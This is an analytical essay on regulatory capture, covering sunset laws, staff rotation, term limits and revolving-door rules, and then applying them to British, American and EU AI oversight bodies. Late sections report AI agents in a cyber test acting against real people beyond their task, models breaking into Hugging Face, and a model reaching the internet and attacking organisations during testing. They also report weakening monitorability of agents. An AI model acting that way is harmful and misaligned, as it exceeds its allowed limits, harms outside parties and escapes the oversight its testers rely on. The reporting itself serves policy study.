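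The mildest version of a sunset law is a compulsory review with no expiry date. Since 1998 the Federal Communications Commission has had to examine its telecommunications rules every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. If it does nothing, the rules stay in force. This prevents the industry from ending rules by delaying their renewal, but it also lets an agency treat the review as a formality.

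Texas applies this milder version to some bodies, including its river authorities, which face sunset reviews but cannot be abolished through them. Nine of the 12 entities under review in the 2024–25 cycle had this protection, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). The legislature still adopted 76% of the commission's funding and statutory recommendations, close to its usual rate. Many of those changes may have concerned the other three entities, so this is only weak evidence that reviews work without a threat of abolition. But it raises doubts about the Archbridge Institute's view that sunset laws need a credible threat of expiry to bring meaningful gains.

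## Since 2000: term lengths, staff rotation and the promise of later jobs

Term limits and staff rotation replace the people in an agency, whereas a sunset clause threatens the agency itself. A term limit caps how long one person may hold a regulatory post, and rotation reassigns officials to oversee different firms or regions within the same service. Both remedies follow from Tirole's point that long relationships help sustain hidden bargains. If those relationships were the only cause of capture, an agency could age safely as long as no official dealt with the same firm for long.

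Experiments with secret bribes support the idea. Evidence from working agencies is less encouraging, partly because an official who leaves a post early needs another job, which the regulated industry can often offer.

### Bribes between partners and between strangers

In June 1998 the German government issued a directive calling for regular staff rotation in parts of the civil service prone to corruption. It is hard to tell whether such a policy works, because nobody can reliably measure bribery before and after, and governments usually act after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, mostly with students. A journal published the experiment in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

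In each round, a participant playing a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and an official who accepted received triple the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the other 16 people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings, representing the chance of getting caught. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

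An official who cares only about the present round will keep the bribe and decide honestly, because that pays 6 talers more. A firm that expects this will offer nothing. In a lasting partnership, though, the firm can bribe again after a favour and stop after a refusal. Abbink already had results from an experiment in which 18 pairs stayed together for 30 rounds. In the new sessions, 54 people played the same game, but each firm met a randomly chosen official every round.

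When officials were rotated instead of staying paired with one firm, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms offered nothing in two-thirds of the rounds with rotation, and officials who did receive an offer were less likely to do the firm a favour.

Later experiments consistently found that rotation reduced corrupt behaviour by officials, but they differed on whether it reduced bribe offers by firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation reduced the shares of accepted bribes and harmful decisions but left the share of firms offering bribes unchanged. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour when they faced strangers. German participants playing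 firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

Abbink rotated officials in the laboratory more thoroughly than any government could, and one decision in seven was still corrupt. Participants also learned nothing about what happened in other pairs, so an official could not find out whether a firm had rewarded earlier officials. That is realistic for cash bribes but not for jobs, because officials can often see which former colleagues a firm has hired.

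### What rotation costs: the case of bank supervision

Abbink's experiment left out the costs of rotation, such as training people for new posts and paying for staff who can handle a wider range of work. American bank supervisors now face this trade-off. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many banks. In November 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the FDIC rotated the examiners in charge of inspecting large banks but not certain case managers. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the auditors thought this made the agency more susceptible to capture. They raised the point again in a letter described in Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026). The auditors were warning about a risk and did not find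 that any case manager had been lenient with a bank.

The FDIC also lost 20% of its staff in 2025, largely through government restructuring. Alix, in *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover*, reports a 2026 survey in which 35% of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was less experienced than those in previous years. Among banks whose main regulator is the FDIC, the figure was 42%. Bankers may miss a familiar examiner for reasons the public does not share. Staff cuts also differ from planned rotation, but rotation too would send banks examiners who did not know them.

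Governments can also rotate whole agencies. American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which uses the rotation schedule to study the effects of strict supervision in a crisis, also treats state examiners as more lenient. Rotation means the stricter supervisor regularly checks each bank, but it evidently did not make state supervisors equally strict. Both kinds of supervisor deal with a bank for limited periods, so something other than the length of contact must explain much of the difference.

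### Longer terms and lower electricity prices

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, tested how term length affects the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. A utility will ask for higher prices when its costs rise but has no reason to say when they fall, so its customers depend on the commission to open a review and lower prices. A captured commission could therefore serve the utility by doing nothing.

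Leaver followed 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. She measured term length by the term set in state law, because commissioners can influence how long they actually serve. If longer terms make capture easier, commissions with long terms should open fewer reviews when costs are falling.

Among utilities whose costs had fallen most, the chance of a review was about 12 percentage points higher where regulators served six-year rather than five-year terms. Term length made no difference for utilities whose costs had risen most. The pattern was similar in the five states that changed their terms during the period, mostly by shortening them. Pennsylvania, for example, cut its term from ten years to five in 1986. In these five states, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms.

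Each extra year of term length was also associated with a household electricity price about 0.067 cents lower per kilowatt-hour, which Leaver calculated would save an average household roughly $20 a year. That assumes annual use of about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, around three times the actual American average, apparently because the figure counted energy from all fuels. The saving was probably nearer $6.

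Leaver's explanation is that regulators want to do a good job but also to look competent. If a commissioner opens a review by mistake, the utility can publicise the error, and the cost figures disclosed at the hearing will prove it. If the commissioner wrongly leaves the utility alone, the utility keeps quiet and outsiders rarely notice. Less able commissioners therefore protect their reputations by being generous to utilities. A short term makes this worse because the next job is closer, so reputation matters more relative to the satisfaction of doing the present job well.

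This explanation does not require bribes or promised favours, but it is still close to capture, since Laffont and Tirole counted a firm's willingness to hold back public criticism among its means of influence. If Leaver is right, short terms strengthen this kind of influence, whereas a simple link between long service and capture would imply that they weaken it.

The study does not show whether individual commissioners become more lenient toward utilities over time, because a commissioner with four-year terms may be reappointed and deal with the same utility for twelve years. Most of the states had four- or six-year terms, so the results provide little evidence about officials who stay for decades.

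Experience is another possible explanation, because commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the work. Leaver could not separate the two effects by following individual commissioners. But in the eleven states that shortened terms between 1976 and 1988, reviews dropped at once, by about 20 percentage points. Commissioners had not yet lost any experience, which suggests that their incentives had changed.

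The records also often did not show whether the utility or the commission had asked for a review. If utilities had been behind the extra reviews, prices should have risen with longer terms, but they fell. Leaver did not recommend permanent appointments, however. Regulators may be open to both bribes and criticism, and the utilities in this sample may have used criticism only because it was cheaper.

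### Why a job can work where a bribe fails

According to Leaver, laws had largely stopped commissioners from moving into the industry they regulated. De Chiara and Schwarz examine what happens when that route is open. In their model, a firm that lasts indefinitely deals with a series of experts who each work at the agency for one period and then leave. One period is the shortest possible term, so the model shows what capture remains under the strictest term limit.

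The legislature begins by adopting a rule that the firm may sell a new product each period unless the agency's expert reports evidence of danger. Each period then has four steps:

1. The product turns out to be dangerous with probability *q*. The legislature announces any bonus for reporting danger.
2. The expert investigates and finds proof if the product is dangerous. With probability *η* (eta) this proof is impossible to hide. Otherwise the expert can hide it at a personal cost of *c*, but can never forge it.
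3. The firm sells the product and gains *G*, unless the expert has reported danger.
4. The expert leaves the agency, and the firm may offer a job.

The firm wants experts to hide proof in return for a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. But by the time it has to offer that job, it already has its approval and gains nothing more from that expert by paying extra. Its only reason to pay is that later experts are watching, and they will all report truthfully if it ever fails to reward a lenient one.

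The values behind one of De Chiara and Schwarz's figures show how the bargain works: *q* = 0.5, *η* = 0.8, *c* = 0.5 and *G* = 20. The product is dangerous in half of all periods, and in a fifth of those the expert can hide the proof. Capture therefore wins the firm an extra approval in one period out of ten, worth 2 per period on average. In return, the firm must pay the extra salary, *p*, in the 60% of periods when the expert reports no danger, because it cannot tell experts who hid proof from those who found none.

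With a discount factor *d*, the firm keeps its promise if

*p* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (2 − 0.6*p*).

The left side is what the firm saves by cheating one expert, and the right side is what it loses later. An expert who can hide proof will do so if *p* covers the cost of hiding it, 0.5, plus any bonus the legislature offers for reporting it. Solving the firm's condition in general terms gives the largest extra salary it can credibly promise:

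*dq*(1 − *η*)*G* / (1 − *dqη*).

If the discount factor *d* is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise up to about 2.8. That exceeds the expert's cost of 0.5, so the legislature needs to offer a bonus of about 2.3 to make honesty at least as rewarding. A less patient firm can credibly promise less. When *d* is about 0.23, the most it can promise is 0.5, and at any lower *d* capture is impossible even without a bonus.

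A threshold of 0.23 is very low. The discount factor here applies to the time between a firm's successive dealings with the agency, so a firm with an annual factor of 0.9 could sustain the bargain even if it dealt with the agency only once every 14 years. The figures are illustrative, and an industry with less to gain from each approval would need a higher discount factor.

The same arrangement does not work with secret bribes. The next expert can see the last expert's report but not whether the firm paid, so the firm loses nothing by breaking its promise to pay. Paying in advance does not help, because an expert who already has the money has no reason to hide anything. Experts could warn each other about firms that cheat, but in the model this works only if they lose nothing by sending a warning. In practice, they would risk exposing the bribe.

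Hiring is public and legal, and people in the industry can usually estimate a salary from a job title. But in the example, five out of six experts who receive the extra salary had found nothing to hide, so outsiders could not identify the lenient ones from the firm's hiring record. The bargain can also work as an unspoken norm, with no meeting or agreement for investigators to discover.

Term limits can therefore break up a bargain that depends on the same official staying in office, but not an industry's custom of rewarding lenient officials. They may even strengthen that custom. If officials have to leave after a few years, more of them will be looking for work at any given time, and new recruits will see more examples of former officials being rewarded.

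The model does not by itself explain why capture would increase with an agency's age. But a real agency starts with no former staff, so its first officials can't see how the industry treats people who leave, and a norm might take years to form. Capture would then have a cause linked to the agency's age even if no official stayed long, though De Chiara and Schwarz did not model this.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

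The American patent office is a good place to study such behaviour because it records who made each decision. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied about a million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2015 in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Law firms file most applications for inventors and often recruit examiners. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Examiners who leave for law firms usually go after only a few years.

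These examiners approved applications from the firms that later hired them 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than applications from other firms. They were also more lenient towards firms that might have hired them. Approval rates were about 5 points higher for other firms in the future employer's postal district, even after accounting for differences between examiners and between cities.

An examiner might have favoured a firm out of admiration and later joined it for the same reason. Three facts make admiration less likely to be the main explanation. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick out a favourite firm's best work. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth, compared with 16 in strong years, when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the patents examiners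 granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where examiners had gone to college, because people often look for work near their old colleges. Examiners who later left for law firms approved more applications from firms near their colleges, while those who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The favouritism thus came from examiners who went on to leave, as every examiner would have to under a limit on years of service.

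The study confirms only part of De Chiara and Schwarz's mechanism. It shows that examiners favoured likely employers, but not that this helped them get hired. Tabakovic and Wollmann accept that leniency may not be the main thing law firms look for. Examiners may simply not want to annoy people they could soon be asking for a job.

In some fields, being strict may help a regulator win a later job more than being lenient. De Chiara and Schwarz cite work by DeHaan and colleagues on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Lawyers who pursued cases more aggressively were slightly more likely to join law firms later, although those who moved to jobs in Washington tended to be laxer. Law firms that defend companies against the commission may want to hire lawyers who have shown skill at pursuing such cases.

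### Hiring bans and waiting periods

If firms reward experts with later jobs, a legislature can forbid those jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz compare a blanket ban on former experts working in the industry with a conditional ban that applies only to experts who reported nothing against the firm. Both prevent capture in their model because the firm can no longer reward silence. The conditional ban does less harm because experts who report danger can still take their knowledge to the industry.

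The size of that saving depends on how useful former regulators are to industry. Suppose each dangerous product in the example does 30 of harm. Capture lets one through in every ten periods, for a net loss to society of 10.5 each time, or 1.05 per period on average. A blanket ban is better than tolerating capture only if an expert's knowledge is worth less than 1.05 to the industry. A conditional ban preserves half of that value, so it is better than tolerating capture if the knowledge is worth less than 2.1. Above that, the legislature would do better to allow capture or, if it can raise the money cheaply enough, pay the bonus for honest reports.

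A conditional ban also gives experts a reason to look harder for evidence, since finding it keeps later jobs open to them. But it can tempt a firm to spend too little on safety, because the firm may hire an expert who finds a problem. And if an expert could invent evidence, the ban would reward doing so. To address this, De Chiara and Schwarz propose letting firms appeal to other experts, as patent applicants and drug companies already can.

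American procurement rules similarly bar officials who award a contract above a certain value from accepting pay from the contractor for a time afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest barring patent examiners from working for law firms to which they have granted patents, or at least patents that later prove unimportant. The patent office grants 63% of the applications it decides, so the stricter version would bar examiners from almost any firm whose work they had handled regularly. Applying the milder version would mean waiting years for citations to accumulate. De Chiara and Schwarz think only a blanket ban may work for decisions that are hard to classify as lenient or strict, such as the size of a fine.

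When officials make several decisions before leaving, the ban should depend on the early ones. An official who is lenient at the start then loses the chance of a job with the firm, so the firm can offer one only to officials who began by ruling against it. If only the later decisions counted, the firm could always seek leniency at the start.

Many countries use a milder restriction called a cooling-off period, which makes former officials wait before they join the industry. A job two years away is worth less to an official than one available now, so the promise of it is less tempting. De Chiara and Schwarz find that the wait should also depend on what the official reported. They doubt that a single length suits every agency, and a badly chosen length can leave the public, the firm and the official worse off.

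Any of these rules can fail if it is too narrow. A firm could reward a friendly official through a consultancy or a think tank, or firms could take turns hiring each other's regulators. Closing off jobs may also bring back bribes if an outside party can enforce them. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a firm would prefer such bribes to jobs if more than about 84% of the money reached the official, with the rest lost to the cost of arranging a secret deal. A crackdown on bribery raises that cost but may push firms back towards offering jobs, so a government needs to address both.

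Hiring bans may also reduce regulators' expertise. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms than commissioners elsewhere. States that passed the laws may have differed in other ways, but the finding is a problem for reformers, especially if Leaver is right that shorter terms make commissions more timid. Among state legislators, by contrast, bans seem to lengthen careers. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that after states restricted lobbying by former members, fewer new candidates entered politics and sitting legislators became more likely to run again.

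In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a legislature may sometimes prefer less expert officials, because a firm has less reason to win over people who would probably miss the evidence anyway. The legislature then has to accept that they will miss more of the dangerous products. Tabakovic and Wollmann, by contrast, are wary of bans on later jobs because good people might not apply to the patent office without the prospect of a better job afterwards. Setting aside favours to likely employers, patents granted by examiners who eventually left for law firms were cited 6% to 9% more by later patents than those granted by their colleagues.

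Repeated dealings can also support bargains that benefit the public. A utility will hesitate to build a power station if its regulator might refuse to let prices cover the cost. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, showed that firms have little incentive to invest when managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs can strengthen that incentive by giving each side a reason to keep its word. A reform that breaks up every long relationship would end these bargains as well as the corrupt ones.

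Leaver proposed changing who is appointed rather than shortening their terms. Mid-career professionals in short posts have the most to fear from criticism, so there may be a case for appointing older career civil servants, who would have fewer future employers to impress. A firm could still offer them a consultancy in retirement.

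## 2023 to 2026: what the first AI institutes' record shows

Researchers usually had to reconstruct the early years of the old commissions from archives, but they can observe the AI institutes' early years as they happen. Since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body that tests advanced AI models or oversees the companies that build them, though only the European one can punish a developer.

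### Three bodies and their powers

The British body began work in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It has no statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when MPs asked in July 2025 whether it would get any, the government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The government gave much the same answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions.

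The institute therefore tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. By spring 2026 it had access agreements with the major developers, had tested more than 30 models and had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the science and technology department it then belonged to. In July the government broke up that department, and *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet would take over responsibility for the institute. A further £120 million followed in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

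The American body also dates from November 2023, when the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within its standards agency to help carry out an executive order by President Biden. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, writes that it now mainly tests for demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that it has no mandate to enforce anything or to make developers report incidents.

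By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of January 2024. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. The office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

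### Can industry capture a body that cannot punish?

Only the AI Office is a regulator in the ordinary sense. But the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model only reports and doesn't punish anyone, much like a testing institute. An institute would therefore be captured if it softened, delayed or left out findings to suit developers, at the expense of the public that relies on those findings.

Whether developers would seek that depends on what happens after a bad report. In the earlier railway example, the railway would have paid nothing for the agency's silence if the legislature had intended to give the railway 100 million whatever the agency reported. A British or American test result does not by itself stop a model's release, so developers have less at stake than a drug company awaiting approval. They still have something to lose, because customers read the findings, as do legislators considering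 binding rules.

Governments may adopt those rules. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the British institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister replied that a number of the images were already illegal. If governments make releases depend on test results, developers will have much more to gain from a softened report, and the pressure on the testers will jump, however old the institute is by then.

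The institutes also depend on developers for access to models. A railway commission could demand a company's accounts, but the British institute cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's consent. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Staff who value that access might hesitate to write harsh criticism even if no one threatens them.

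Access also varies in depth. Mehta notes that national institutes often get shallower access than a developer's own testers, and suggests weighting test hours by depth. On the paper's illustrative scale, an hour with a model's full internals counts as 1 and an hour of ordinary outside use as 0.2, so 500 hours of ordinary use count the same as 100 hours with full internals. A developer could therefore punish an institute discreetly by giving it access to every new model but making that access shallower each time.

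Developers also depend on the institutes. A developer that refuses an institute access loses expert testing and government goodwill, and the refusal will look odd if its rivals keep cooperating. It may also strengthen the case for compulsory testing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

The timing of a warning matters as much as its wording. A warning delivered a week before a release can change the release, but three months later it mostly serves as a record. A finding that some companies protect their models better than others is of little use to customers unless they learn which companies those are.

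The last stake is later employment. De Chiara and Schwarz describe a bargain in which firms reward lenient officials with jobs. It works only if current officials can see how earlier leavers fared. An institute full of young specialists whose skills developers want will soon have many former staff whose careers current officials can observe.

### Evidence of closeness

The AI Security Institute advertises on its website that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Her move is not evidence of how she ran the institute. Hiring from developers is hard to avoid when few other people know how to test these models, but it may still bring the industry's assumptions into an institute, the process that Kwak called cultural capture.

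Not everyone who has left a job at an institute has joined a developer. In September 2026 Jade Leung stepped down as the British institute's chief technology officer for personal reasons and became its vice-chair. Leung's new outside post is a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

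The institute shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This is sensible, because publishing a working attack method before the developer has fixed the weakness would help attackers. A right to see findings early also gives a developer much less power than a right to edit or withhold them. Each developer's rights depend on its agreement with the institute, so the wording of these agreements matters more for capture than their number.

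AI companies also have a financial link to the government, though not to the institute itself. In October 2026 the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab will not evaluate their products. But the ministers who accepted the credits must also decide whether to regulate the two companies.

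The US centre has brought in a company, Scale, to help design its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale released a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The Consumer Product Safety Commission similarly relied on outsiders when it let a trade association write the standard for swimming-pool slides. Scale's main business has been supplying data to AI developers, which could give it a reason to favour them, but a single benchmark is weak evidence of capture.

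The American centre's silence is more worrying, because a body that can only inform the public loses most of its value when it stops publishing. Developers may have wanted this silence, but so may the White House, and outsiders can't tell from the silence alone whose wishes the centre is following.

Parliament has also had trouble getting answers from the British institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date then proposed fell in a parliamentary recess. The institute was changing departments that summer, which may be the whole explanation. Still, legislators who cannot question an agency have to trust its reports.

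### Findings developers might not welcome

On December 2, 2026, the British institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report one would not expect from a captured agency. AI systems increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and developers often use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. The report tracked the properties that make this kind of monitoring work and found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

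The institute used its privileged access to test models before their release, reached an unflattering conclusion and published it. Two things limit what this proves. The report's main finding concerns a trend across advanced models, which is easier for any one developer to accept than a finding that its own product is unsafe. And an institute whose job is to study danger has its own reasons to report that danger is growing. A harder test would be publishing a report that stopped a named developer's launch or lost it a large contract.

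*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced the findings of an earlier report. Testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The announcement also praised the "huge strides" companies were making. The report itself was not meant to recommend policies.

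The institute has also published bad news about itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and by October had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its work. The disclosure is some evidence of the institute's honesty, but little evidence of its independence from developers, because the mistake was its own.

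The European record is shorter, but the EU's AI rules carry penalties. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

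As of early December, the Commission had not formally opened a case. Any case may be weak, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

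The AI Office questioned two of the most prominent AI companies within three months of getting its powers. This is the kind of action Bernstein expected of a young agency, but almost any regulator would have done the same after the publicity the incidents received. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so the episode doesn't show whether the AI Office could discover something a developer preferred to hide.

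### Politics moved faster than age

The largest changes to the British and American bodies came from governments. Britain renamed its institute about 15 months after founding it, and the United States renamed its own after about 19 months. Neither body had existed long enough for the slow changes Bernstein described, or for officials and firms to build decades of mutual trust.

Ministers presented the British change as a matter of focus. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interpreted the change as a turn towards military and security uses of AI in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. However, the British institute kept its less military interests, as the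 December report on monitoring shows. Developers had even less to do with its move between departments in 2026. The Institute for Government describes most of that reorganisation as a return to the arrangements before 2023.

The American centre has changed more. Trump revoked Biden's order and issued a deregulatory plan for AI, and Mehta describes the centre as now putting innovation first. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although they belong to a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department. The centre was less than three years old when it came under this pressure, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was fifty when it faced something similar.

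A critic could answer that developers lobbied for the political change, and so captured the centre through the politicians who oversee it. Carpenter and Moss would count that as corrosive capture if someone could show that the industry had sought the change and that it harmed the public. It still would not support the life-cycle theory, because the cause would be an election and the lobbying around it.

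### Measuring industry influence over AI policy

Early research relied on the opinions of insiders. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be missing, weak or too heavily weighted towards some goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, thirteen named advocacy, and nine named the management of information. The interviews show where these experts expected capture to happen, but don't measure how often it did.

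In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one of those channels, in which firms could gain control of a decision by overwhelming the agency with technical material. They trace this idea to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the evidence each cited.

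Business commenters supplied less evidence than others, after controlling for comment length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Self-citation was common in every group, although a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of it. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the view that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

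The word "alone" limits the finding, because the study measured what commenters supplied and not what agencies did with it. Other research it cites has found that well-resourced commenters, businesses in particular, have disproportionate influence on final rules, so a firm may be able to influence a rule without citing sources. The study also left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, so its sample is weak evidence about ordinary citizens. The sample doesn't cover private meetings either.

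A testing institute faces a different version of the problem, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model, whereas anyone can cite a published paper in a comment. The information advantage that Tran and colleagues did not find in public dockets could therefore still exist in the institutes' testing, where nobody has yet measured it.

### What drift towards industry would look like

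The table lists observations that would tell us more about whether the AI institutes are being captured than friendly speeches or the presence of former employees of developers, which will not settle the question in the coming years. It also gives innocent explanations for each observation that researchers would have to rule out.

| Where to look | Sign of drift | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
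| Publication | Testing continues, but critical reports arrive later or stop | Ministers impose secrecy, or staff are short of time |
| Severity | Outside testers keep finding serious faults that the institute missed or played down | Outsiders tested a later version of the model |
| Access agreements | Developers gain the right to approve wording or delay a report | The clause covers only trade secrets and dangerous details |
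| Later jobs | Testers judge their future employers' models more leniently than colleagues do | Testers join firms whose work they already admired |
| EU enforcement | The Commission keeps dropping strong cases or stretches the research exemption | Courts narrow the law, or companies fix the problem |

The jobs comparison would be the most convincing because it could use the method of Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners. But an institute would have to record who tested each model, as the patent office records who examined each application, and with about a hundred technical staff it would take years to accumulate enough cases.

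Even if the three bodies clearly became more lenient, that alone would not show whether ageing was the cause. They were founded within about three months of each other, so any industry-wide change will reach them all at almost the same age. If the British institute softened after a change of government while the AI Office did not, politics would be the more likely cause. If both softened gradually under several governments, ageing would become more plausible. The best comparison would be with an institute that another country founds around 2030. If it were just as lenient towards the same developers as the older ones, age would explain very little.

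## Sunset clauses, term limits and redesign for AI institutes

Governments can guard against capture before it is proven. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed expiry dates, scheduled reviews and new structures for the bodies that test or oversee AI. No AI institute has yet lapsed under a sunset clause or lost its testing work to a new agency, so any conclusion about how these remedies would work for AI is an inference from evidence in other fields.

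The remedies also address different causes: repeated dealings between developers and testers, fading public attention, and government changes to a body's purpose.

### What happens if nobody acts

In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code and training data, but they would not have to pass the tests. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

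The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House bill, would establish the American centre in law for the first time. As drafted in June 2026, the bill would leave testing voluntary and give the centre no power to regulate. The House science committee approved it unanimously that month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also write the centre into law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that this draft would let federal law temporarily override state AI regulation.

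The EU's AI Act relies on reviews instead. Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess how enforcement has worked, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If the Commission finds shortcomings, it may propose changes, including a separate EU agency. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), did not change Article 112 but restated how long the Commission may keep its powers to adjust details of the Act.

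| Law or proposal | What has a time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing, seven years | Testing ends |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre's statute, five years | The centre loses its statutory basis |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The override of state AI laws, three years | States can regulate again |
| EU AI Act, delegated powers | The Commission's power to adjust details, five years | The power renews itself |
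| EU AI Act, Article 112 | An enforcement review, due by August 2, 2031 | The Act and the AI Office continue |

What happens if a term expires without renewal matters more than the length of the term. Developers who disliked compulsory testing could end it by blocking a single renewal bill. But to keep state laws preempted, they would need a new vote after three years, and legislators could demand stronger testing in return.

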